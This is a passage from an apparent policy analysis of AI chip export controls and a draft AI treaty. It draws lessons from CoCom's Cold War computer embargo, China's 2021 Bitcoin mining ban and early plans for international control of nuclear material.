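| November 2026 | The Commerce Department formally repeals the diffusion rule and requires new licences for several friendly countries |

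Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia called the diffusion rule "sweeping overreach". In April 2025, officials banned the export of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, because they considered it a security risk. Three months later, the government let Nvidia sell it there again. By the end of the year, the president was ready to allow the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the arithmetic used in training.

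Congress may make the next change. The defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, for at least 18 months. Nvidia had already stopped selling the licensed H200s, according to Eastland. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the act could also make it harder for later administrations to loosen the rules.

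Washington's policy has been steadier on the most important point, with presidents from both parties keeping Nvidia's most powerful chips out of China since October 2022. When the government changes an export rule, customers can usually keep using the chips they already have. But if it also controlled a lock on those chips, the same change could stop data centres that were already running.

### What allies would be accepting

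The diffusion rule gave American allies a reason to worry even though it never took full effect. It let 18 friendly countries buy chips without a national limit but set limits for about 120 others. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second group, including Poland, which belongs to NATO. The European Commission objected the day the rule was announced, arguing that the United States should see European buyers as an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

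The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad also treats some friendly countries harshly. It extends the licence requirement beyond Southeast Asia and Brazil to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for a status that would exempt their manufacturers from a licence requirement, and face immediate disruption unless the US has already approved them. Under the Match Act, another part of the defence package, Washington would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would impose its own rules on their companies if negotiations failed.

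Tracking also gives foreign companies a commercial grievance. Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so they must send Nvidia data about their hardware while their American rivals, which Nvidia also supplies, need not. The data could reveal how many chips a company has and how heavily it uses them.

In return, the bill's supporters offer allies the possibility of easier access to chips. The May 2025 text says that better tracking could allow looser export rules and larger shipments to more countries. That could appeal to a government that wants chips more than it minds being watched, since most governments can't make their own. But the bill only requires the Commerce Department to recommend such changes to Congress. An ally would have to accept the trackers first and hope that a later administration was still willing to loosen the rules.

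## CoCom's embargo on computers for the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, America's allies accepted joint limits on computer sales to the Soviet bloc. They set the limits through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated in Paris from January 1950 to March 1994. No other group of states has tried for so long to control computing hardware. By the mid-1980s, CoCom's members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and their companies made nearly all the advanced computers outside the Soviet bloc.

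### An agreement without a treaty

CoCom kept three secret lists of goods that members shouldn't sell to communist countries. One covered nuclear materials, another weapons, and the third civilian goods with military uses, including computers. A government had to request an exception to sell a listed item, and every other member had to agree, but governments could decide for themselves on the less sensitive half of the civilian list.

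Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement". It had no treaty behind it and couldn't punish members. Each country licensed its own exporters and relied on its own customs officers to catch offenders. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and no computer of its own until 1976.

A member country could evade the rules by not asking CoCom to approve a sale. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government supported the sale because a French company already sold similar machines there, but France had never sought CoCom's approval and didn't admit to the sales. CoCom therefore refused the American request. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked such evasions for years because it feared that pressure on its allies would break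 up the committee.

Goods could also get round the embargo through neutral countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that about $11 million worth of specialised computers and related equipment had passed legally through Austria to East Germany that summer. The United States tried to close such routes by requiring foreign companies to get its permission before reselling American goods. Some allies thought this infringed their sovereignty.

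### Richard Müller's computers

Richard Müller, a West German trader, supplied the Soviet bloc with Western electronics from the early 1970s. At one time he controlled more than 75 companies in six countries, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

The US government put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. Over the next two years he still bought two VAX 11-780 computers from the West German branch of their American maker, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), ordering through a company called Deutsche Integrated Time. TIME reported that American officials later lost track of both machines.

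In late 1983 he tried to move seven more VAX computers to the Soviet Union. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States, and part of the shipment left South Africa on the Swedish ship Elgaren. American officials warned West Germany one day before the ship was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but an appeals court reversed him while the ship was in port. Customs officers detained the equipment on 9 November.

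Other crates had already reached Sweden, which didn't belong to CoCom. Swedish officials stopped them in the port of Helsingborg an hour before the crates were due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). American officials called the cargo a complete missile guidance system, which was misleading because a VAX was a general-purpose computer. The Pentagon later reported that the Soviets valued the VAX for designing microchips.

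The seizures depended on a tip, a quick appeal and the help of a neutral government. The paperwork that CoCom members required had not stopped the computers from leaving the United States. The Defense Department eventually traded the VAXes seized in West Germany for an old IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

### The Farewell papers

The West learned how large the Soviet effort was from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* (1995), he photographed about 4,000 KGB documents on the collection of Western technology, and France told the United States about him in the summer of 1981. The Pentagon's 1985 report doesn't mention Vetrov, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* connects the documents he photographed with the report's findings.

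Soviet weapons designers sent requests for particular machines and documents to a government commission, which passed the approved ones to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The commission reserved about half a billion roubles a year for purchases. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents.

A separate programme bought factory equipment in bulk, using false customers and front companies much like those in today's chip-smuggling cases. In about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of microchip-making equipment. Traders also shipped as many as 100 million finished circuits a year to the Soviet bloc. The Pentagon identified more than 300 companies in over 30 countries that took part in this trade.

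The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Soviet officials may also have exaggerated how useful the stolen technology was. But the Pentagon reported that the collectors fully or partly met only about a third of the designers' requests each year, and took this as a sign that export controls and other security measures were having some effect.

### Copying IBM and DEC

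The Soviet Union had built its own capable computers, such as the BESM-6 of the 1960s, but its ministries produced many incompatible models and had little software to share. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, partly because thousands of programs already existed for it. The KGB collected IBM's technical documents, and the first Soviet-bloc copies, known as Ryad, went into production in about 1972.

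IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, so the copies started about eight years behind. By then IBM was selling its successor, the System/370, which Soviet engineers copied next. They also copied DEC's PDP-11 and, later, the VAX. A Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor kept the digits of the American part number. DEC's engineers knew about the copying and etched a message in Russian on one VAX chip about stealing the very best.

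Chips became harder to copy as they became more complex. The Pentagon expected that engineers copying a chip would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master the manufacturing process. Even a perfect copy would arrive after the original had gone on sale.

The Pentagon estimated that the West's lead over the Soviets in microelectronics had fallen from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years by 1985, mainly because the Soviets had acquired Western manufacturing equipment. If that equipment helped so much, the embargo must have contributed to the Soviet lag by restricting access to it. The Soviets would presumably have bought more if they could have ordered it openly, with training and spare parts.

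But the same report attributes the continuing Soviet need for Western technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Soviet factories often struggled to turn a working device into a reliable product they could make in large numbers, and smuggling could not give them that ability. The planned economy would probably have fallen behind even without an embargo. The embargo lengthened the delay, but there is no good way to estimate by how many years.

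### Four milling machines

The most damaging breach that CoCom discovered involved machine tools and the computers that guided them. John Walker, an American who spied on the US Navy for the Soviet Union, had revealed that the United States could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade agency began looking for machines that could shape quieter propellers.

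The Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg Trade supplied the computers to guide them. Each machine could control movement along nine axes at once, so it could cut complicated curves. The catalogue price was $4 million to $5 million a machine.

CoCom's rules would have blocked the sale, so both companies applied for licences with false papers that described the machines as two-axis models for a civilian site in Leningrad. No Japanese inspector questioned the application or noticed that Toshiba had shipped a different model. Engineers from Japan and Norway then travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, some of which ended up in a naval shipyard.

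Western intelligence apparently knew nothing about the sale until 1985. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* gives more than one account of the discovery. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The sale became public in April 1987.

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. Japan disputed the damage, and the Soviet Union had also made progress on its own. Even if the American figure was ten times too high, the cost to the West was more than a hundred times the price of the machines.

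The penalties were much smaller. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. Japan also barred the company from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. The chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and charged its manager with giving false information.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Some wanted to ban all Toshiba products, but IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other American companies lobbied against this because they depended on Toshiba's parts. A 1988 law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trade for three years. It also barred the American government from buying from their parent companies, with some exceptions.

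The scandal led to better enforcement. Japan planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80 and raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. It also changed its export law, which had let the trade ministry restrict exports only for economic reasons, according to the US National Academies. Norway, which had only six export licensing officials, proposed heavier penalties. Investigators found that Kongsberg had worked with French, West German, Italian and British companies on similar sales since the early 1970s. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) concludes that few NATO members had been enforcing their laws properly.

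### Supercomputers under guard

In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers. The US and Japanese governments agreed informally on how to control supercomputer exports, and formalized the agreement in 1991. Soviet bloc countries could not buy the machines, but buyers in some other countries could if they accepted conditions on their use.

The buyer typically had to keep the computer in a guarded building and admit only approved users, who could not be citizens of embargoed countries. The computer kept a log of who used it and for how long. The manufacturer or government officials could inspect the log and check that the work matched the purpose on the licence. These safeguards were an early form of the monitored data centre in the draft AI treaty.

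India accepted such conditions for a Cray X-MP/14, which it received in 1988 to forecast the monsoon. It had wanted a faster model, but Washington refused because India might use it to design nuclear weapons. The conditions were practical because supercomputers were rare, cost millions of dollars and needed regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers. An inspector could easily check that a Cray was still in Delhi, but the log was less useful for judging what the machine was being used for. Weather forecasting and weapons research both involve simulating moving fluids, and a user could give a program a harmless name.

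India also began building its own supercomputers. Its PARAM 8000, completed in 1991, combined many commercially available processors. By then, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the American controls had become "rigorous and cumbersome".

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1987, the National Academies supported export controls, provided that countries applied them together. Their report *Balancing the National Interest* said that controls would work only if every technologically advanced country outside the Soviet bloc took part and companies could understand the rules. But it estimated that the existing controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*.

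The collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 removed much of the reason to accept such costs. A British official told the National Academies that CoCom's lists were hard to understand and "even harder to implement", and proposed a new list with at most 12 categories. CoCom adopted a much shorter list in 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union broke up. Western governments now wanted to trade with Russia and support its reforms, and they closed CoCom in 1994.

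CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It kept common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods but dropped CoCom's veto, so each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale. Members tell each other about certain sales and refusals. The arrangement is not directed at any named enemy, so members don't have to agree on whom they are trying to stop.

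Every member must still consent to changes to the lists. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it has used this rule to block updates, and several Western members have coordinated new controls on chip technology outside the arrangement.

### When home computers reached the limit

CoCom's limits on computers had been losing their meaning since well before it closed. A limit based on speed is easy to write, but computers keep getting faster. Suppose a limit is *k* times the speed of an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers double in speed every *d* years. They will reach the limit after

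*t* = *d* × log₂ *k* years.

If computer speeds double every 18 months, ordinary computers will reach a limit set at ten times their current speed in five years. Setting the limit at a hundred times their current speed delays this by only another five years. The authority must then raise the limit or control consumer products, and it would face the same choice with a fixed limit on AI chips.

CoCom was slow to adjust because every member had to agree. Its computer rules went without a major revision from the mid-1970s until 1984. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* quotes Gould, a member of the National Academies' 1987 panel, calling much of the Pentagon's effort "wishful thinking". American customs officials still spent much of their time trying to stop exports of personal computers, even though factories around the world made them and shops sold them to anyone with cash.

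In 1991 CoCom adopted a general limit of 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Intel's first Pentium, a personal computer processor that went on sale two years later, was several times faster. After CoCom closed, the United States kept its own limits for countries such as Russia and China. The table shows the speed above which exporters needed permission to sell a computer to a military user in those countries.

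| American decision | Limit in Mtops |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every 11 months. That was faster than individual processors were improving, partly because manufacturers were selling ordinary servers that combined many processors.

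Consumer products still caught up with the export limits. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the limit of 2,000 Mtops. The US government had already announced a higher limit, but it wasn't due to take effect until January. Apple ran advertisements that showed tanks surrounding the computer and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon. In 2000 Japan restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2, a games console, because its image processing might help to guide missiles.

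Raising the limits freed these products, but it also let foreign laboratories buy computers that would have been forbidden as supercomputers a few years earlier. The laboratories could also link many permitted computers together, as India had done with processors, because the speed limit applied only to each machine. In 2006 the United States replaced Mtops with a measure that gave the specialised vector processors in some supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones.

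## China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China tried to stop people in the country from using computers to mine the digital currency Bitcoin, whereas CoCom had tried to stop computers from crossing borders. China was better placed to enforce a rule than any international authority would be, because it had state electricity companies, officials in every county and no allies to persuade.

Miners around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's records. Their computers compete to add each new batch of transactions to a shared ledger. A computer attaches a number to the batch and runs both through a fixed formula. If the result is low enough, the miner wins newly created bitcoins. If not, the computer tries another number. No method is faster than trial and error, so a miner with twice as many machines can expect twice the income. Bitcoin miners use chips that do nothing else, unlike the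 graphics cards that Nvidia's limiter slowed down. For an enforcer, mining is much like AI computing, because both take specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and the owners of the hardware profit by running more of it.

### The shutdown

China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power fell from more than 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that Fortune (2021) reported. Mining used about 1.1% of the country's electricity in 2020. Feng wrote in the South China Morning Post that most of the mines were in regions with cheap coal or hydroelectric power, and that the authorities had long tolerated them.

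In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown, and the provinces carried it out. Inner Mongolia drafted rules to revoke the business licences of data centres, telecoms companies and internet cafés that helped miners. It also asked the public to report hidden mines, according to Tang's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown sees Inner Mongolia call on public to report illegal*. Xinjiang's government told power plants in one industrial zone to close the mines there by 9 June. This reportedly shut down 1.9 gigawatts of mining, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021). About 1.9 million H100 chips would use that much power.

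Sichuan followed in mid-June with an order against 26 listed projects. Caixin (2021) gives their locations. The order required state electricity companies to stop supplying any mines they found and local governments to search for more. A former miner told the news agency AFP that teams came to check that the owners had removed their machines (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). Industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week that month.

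During those weeks, several news sites announced a ban in Yunnan province, then retracted the story because the official notice behind it appeared to be fake, according to Barrett (2021) in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining—sort of*.

In September eleven national bodies issued a nationwide notice. It prohibited new mines, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made the ban on new projects part of how Beijing assessed local governments' energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Existing mines had to pay an electricity surcharge until they closed. Sichuan set its surcharge at 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about three times the normal commercial price. Courts began to treat mining contracts as void, so partners in a mine could no longer enforce their agreements. But the notice didn't make it a crime for individuals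 to mine.

### Did mining fall to zero?

China's recorded share of global Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September and was still 21.1% in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

The figures for both the fall and the recovery depend on how researchers locate miners. Most miners join pools, which combine their work and share the rewards, and a pool can see each miner's internet address. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected national totals from a few pools that together handled about a third of the world's mining, and assumed that the rest was spread across countries in the same proportions. Miners can hide their location by connecting through a server in another country. The figures put 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the researchers knew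 of no significant mines in either.

Miners could not have found or built enough hidden sites in one month to supply a fifth of the world's mining. The researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid at first by using foreign servers and later felt safe using Chinese ones.

Their own numbers support this. Miners measure their computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. The recorded total outside China fell from about 121 EH/s in August to 106 in September, even though miners were setting up abroad. China's total rose by 30 EH/s in the same month. Roughly half of the capacity that "returned" to China had therefore probably been counted somewhere else.

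Most of the shutdown was real, however. Miners can't hide the world's total mining power in the same way, because researchers estimate it from how quickly the puzzles are solved. The total fell to its lowest on 27 June, at 57 EH/s, less than a third of its level before the ban.

### Five years later

Illegal mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in late 2025, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Both estimates come from Luxor, which sells services to miners. Luxor combines data from pools with sales of mining machines and the use of its type of software, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). CryptoQuant, a data company, estimated China's share at 15% to 20% in November 2025, according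 to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

| Date | China's share | China's mining power (EH/s) | World total (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22% | 30 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21% | 40 | 188 |
| Late 2025 | 14% | 145 | 1,030 |
| Mid-2026 | 12% | 115 | 940 |

The first three rows are Cambridge's estimates and the last two are Luxor's, so small differences between the two sources mean little. China's share fell after January 2022 mainly because mining grew faster elsewhere. China's own mining power roughly tripled, although much of that growth came from more efficient machines. Philpot attributes the latest decline to low Bitcoin prices and enforcement in Xinjiang.

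Recent mining machines use roughly 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses. At that rate, 115 EH/s would take 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts, more than Xinjiang's June 2021 order cut off. That much banned computing has continued for years under a government that controls its electricity companies, either because it couldn't find the machines or because it had stopped looking hard.

### Where the machines went

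Many miners shipped their machines abroad. Mathis (2021) reported in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the United States had 35.4% of the world's mining power by the end of August 2021, more than double its share in April. The ban doesn't explain all of the increase, since the American share had been rising quickly since January.

Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's Bitcoin mining in August 2021, but it didn't have enough electricity for the miners who had moved there. After repeated power cuts, the government raised taxes on mining and went after unregistered miners. By 2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten for Bitcoin mining.

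The world's mining power had almost returned to its old level by 21 December 2021, less than six months after the low point, and it set a new record in February 2022. China had banned mining partly to reduce carbon emissions, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research that found the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

The ban freed up electricity in China, but an authority trying to reduce computing worldwide would have gained only about half a year from it. A country that banned large AI clusters on its own could expect a similar result, unless other countries refused to take the chips. This is why the draft AI treaty would track chip sales between members and forbid sales to outsiders.

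### Finding the mines that stayed

The miners who remained split their machines among small, scattered sites, and some used off-grid electricity, such as power bought directly from a small hydroelectric dam. Investigators could find them mainly by looking for unusual electricity use, as the national planning commission told local officials to do, or by tracing connections to mining pools.

Jiangsu province used the second method. Its investigators found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). That is an average of 10.8 megawatts, about as much as a site with 10,000 H100s uses. The average per address was 2.4 kilowatts, roughly the consumption of a single mining machine.

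No electricity company would notice a mine drawing 2.4 kilowatts, about as much as a kettle. The investigators could find mines this small only because miners have to stay in contact with a pool. Once they had a miner's internet address, they could match it to an electricity account and find the building. A secret AI laboratory can train a model without any outside connection, so investigators would have to start from its power use, which reveals only much larger sites.

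About a fifth of the addresses in Jiangsu belonged to public institutions. Employees can mine cheaply at work because the employer pays for the power, and a few extra machines are hard to notice in a large institution's electricity bill. In November 2021 the planning commission told provinces to clear miners out of state-owned companies, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*. It also considered punitive electricity prices for institutions that mined while paying the cheaper household rate, according to Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021). The next year Shanghai's economic commission ordered data-centre operators to search their own premises and sign a pledge not to mine.

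The risk of losing a machine may not deter a miner. Suppose a machine earns back its price in a year, after electricity costs. If inspectors confiscate a share *q* of hidden machines each month, a machine lasts 1/*q* months on average and earns 1/(12*q*) times its price. To make hidden mining unprofitable, inspectors would have to find more than one in twelve hidden machines (about 8%) every month, or fewer if courts also imposed heavy fines.

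### Why local officials looked away

Mining brought local governments jobs, investment and higher growth figures, and some offered tax breaks and cheap power to attract it. In Sichuan, dams produced more electricity in the rainy season than the province could easily use, and miners bought the surplus. Many in the industry expected Sichuan to be more lenient than coal-burning regions, because mining with hydropower adds less to emissions.

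Beijing needed these same officials to carry out the ban. Inner Mongolia had its own reason to comply, because it had to cut its energy use per unit of output by 3% in 2021. Elsewhere, the central government had to give officials a reason, so it made enforcing the ban part of their assessments.

China also made an example of Xiao Yi, a former city party chief in Jiangxi province. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for offences that included taking more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes and illegally helping miners, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The sentence is weaker evidence about the ban than it seems, because the accusations went far beyond supporting a mining business. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) describes these wider accusations and traces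 the affair back more than three years before his arrest.

Miners told Reuters in 2025 that they were again using cheap electricity in energy-rich provinces, where developers had also built many new data centres. Reuters didn't show that officials there were protecting them, but a province with spare power and half-empty data centres still has little to gain from searching thoroughly for miners.

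Venezuela's government goes further and mines Bitcoin itself. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, but Philpot quotes a specialist who says the state runs the overwhelming majority of the country's mines. The ban keeps private miners off the household grid while the state uses power the grid can't deliver. An AI authority could face the same problem if a member government closed private data centres but kept its own.

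### How far the comparison goes

A thousand Bitcoin mining machines earn about as much in separate garages as in one hall, but the chips training a large AI model must constantly exchange results. Mining can also stop whenever power runs short, while AI work needs a nearly continuous supply. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, puts the cost of AI sites at $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, compared with $700,000 to $1 million for mining sites. An AI company therefore has fewer places to hide a site and loses much more when inspectors close one.

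On the other hand, an inspector who sees a mining machine can immediately tell that its owner is mining, since the machine has no other use, whereas an AI chip might be running something legal.

China's aims were also more modest than the draft treaty's. China wanted to save energy and limit financial risk, and a ban that stops most mining achieves much of that. But the treaty's authority would fail if it missed one large training run.

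It is becoming less necessary to keep AI chips together. A finished model can already run on scattered chips almost as easily as mining can, because each group of chips can answer different users. Training is also becoming easier to spread out, but it is far behind. In March 2026, developers reported that volunteers in different places had trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, together over the internet, joining and leaving as they liked. The training used about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the draft treaty's ceiling and a fortieth of what GPT-4 needed.

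Training of this kind still requires each site to hold a full working copy of the model. A copy of a model that size needs several data-centre chips with fast links between them, which would fit in one server. The draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to register a server with eight H100s, but it would forbid linking many such servers for a single training run.

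## International control of nuclear material

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the world's nuclear industry. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a country with such a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The talks failed within a year. Governments later settled for an agency that inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them.

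### An owner for the world's uranium

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily enough for a bomb, and enrichment raises that share. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a chemical plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

The American plan began with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the chemical, electrical and telephone industries. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who supervised the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants. The consultants first considered a scheme in which countries would promise not to make bombs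 and inspectors would check. They agreed unanimously that it offered "no prospect of security".

The consultants' main reason was rivalry between nations. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so a country with its own plants would always worry its rivals and tempt them to start secret bomb programmes. An inspector in a national plant would have to guess what the owner intended. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to keep track of scientists as well as uranium. The consultants doubted that able people would accept such dreary work. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them.

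The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run all the dangerous plants and carry out its own weapons research. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. A government that enriched uranium would be breaking the rules whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions.

The plan depended on uranium being a chokepoint. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead.

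The consultants also planned to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no single country could seize them all if the authority collapsed. But they believed that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is impossible.

Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the United States could keep making bombs at first, and Acheson's committee left the date for stopping to be decided later. The consultants accepted that the plan would end the American monopoly sooner (extract in Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

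### Baruch adds a punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the plan's international authority but left uranium mining and refining to private companies.

Baruch's most important change to the consultants' plan concerned punishment. The consultants had left it out because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the government history in OSTI's *international control*. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack, that none of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto. Delegates applauded his speech on 14 June 1946, but in private many called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

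Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the agreement with the veto intact.

### Who goes first?

The Baruch and Gromyko plans put disarmament and inspection in opposite orders. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building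 any.

The argument over the veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only serious punishment would have been war, and countries could go to war without a United Nations vote.

Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes his cables, which suggest that he adjusted his position on inspection partly for appearances. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for inspection bodies. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

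Many American officials didn't want to give up their atomic bombs either. They relied on the bombs to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks on international control and continued them for propaganda.

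In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they were never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American experts had expected.

### Could any version have passed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They doubt that better negotiators or a better draft would have changed the result. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a threat to the survival of Stalin's closed state. They think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in late 1945 or the two countries had equal military power.

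In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks before any country had one. They refused, and historians sympathetic to Bohr, such as Martin Sherwin, regard this as a lost opportunity. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so an official announcement would have told Stalin little that was new, though it might have reduced his suspicion.

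Historians also disagree about Baruch's motives. Several think he made the terms of a sincere plan tougher, while Shane Maddock argues that he designed it as propaganda. If Maddock is right, the 1946 vote is weak evidence of how Stalin would have answered an honest offer. But Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil whoever proposed them, which strongly supports the pessimists' view that he would have refused even an honest offer in 1946. Their case is weaker for 1944, because nobody made an offer then and Soviet records from the period are still sparse.

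### An auditor for national plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and at first it checked only certain nuclear exports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, gave it a much larger task. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons but commits them to negotiate disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. They must also accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Governments had adopted a scheme close to the one the consultants rejected in 1946.

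Inspectors work much like auditors, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains. Each country declares its nuclear sites and keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves them. At each stocktake, the inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a skilled designer could build a bomb with between an eighth and half of these amounts.

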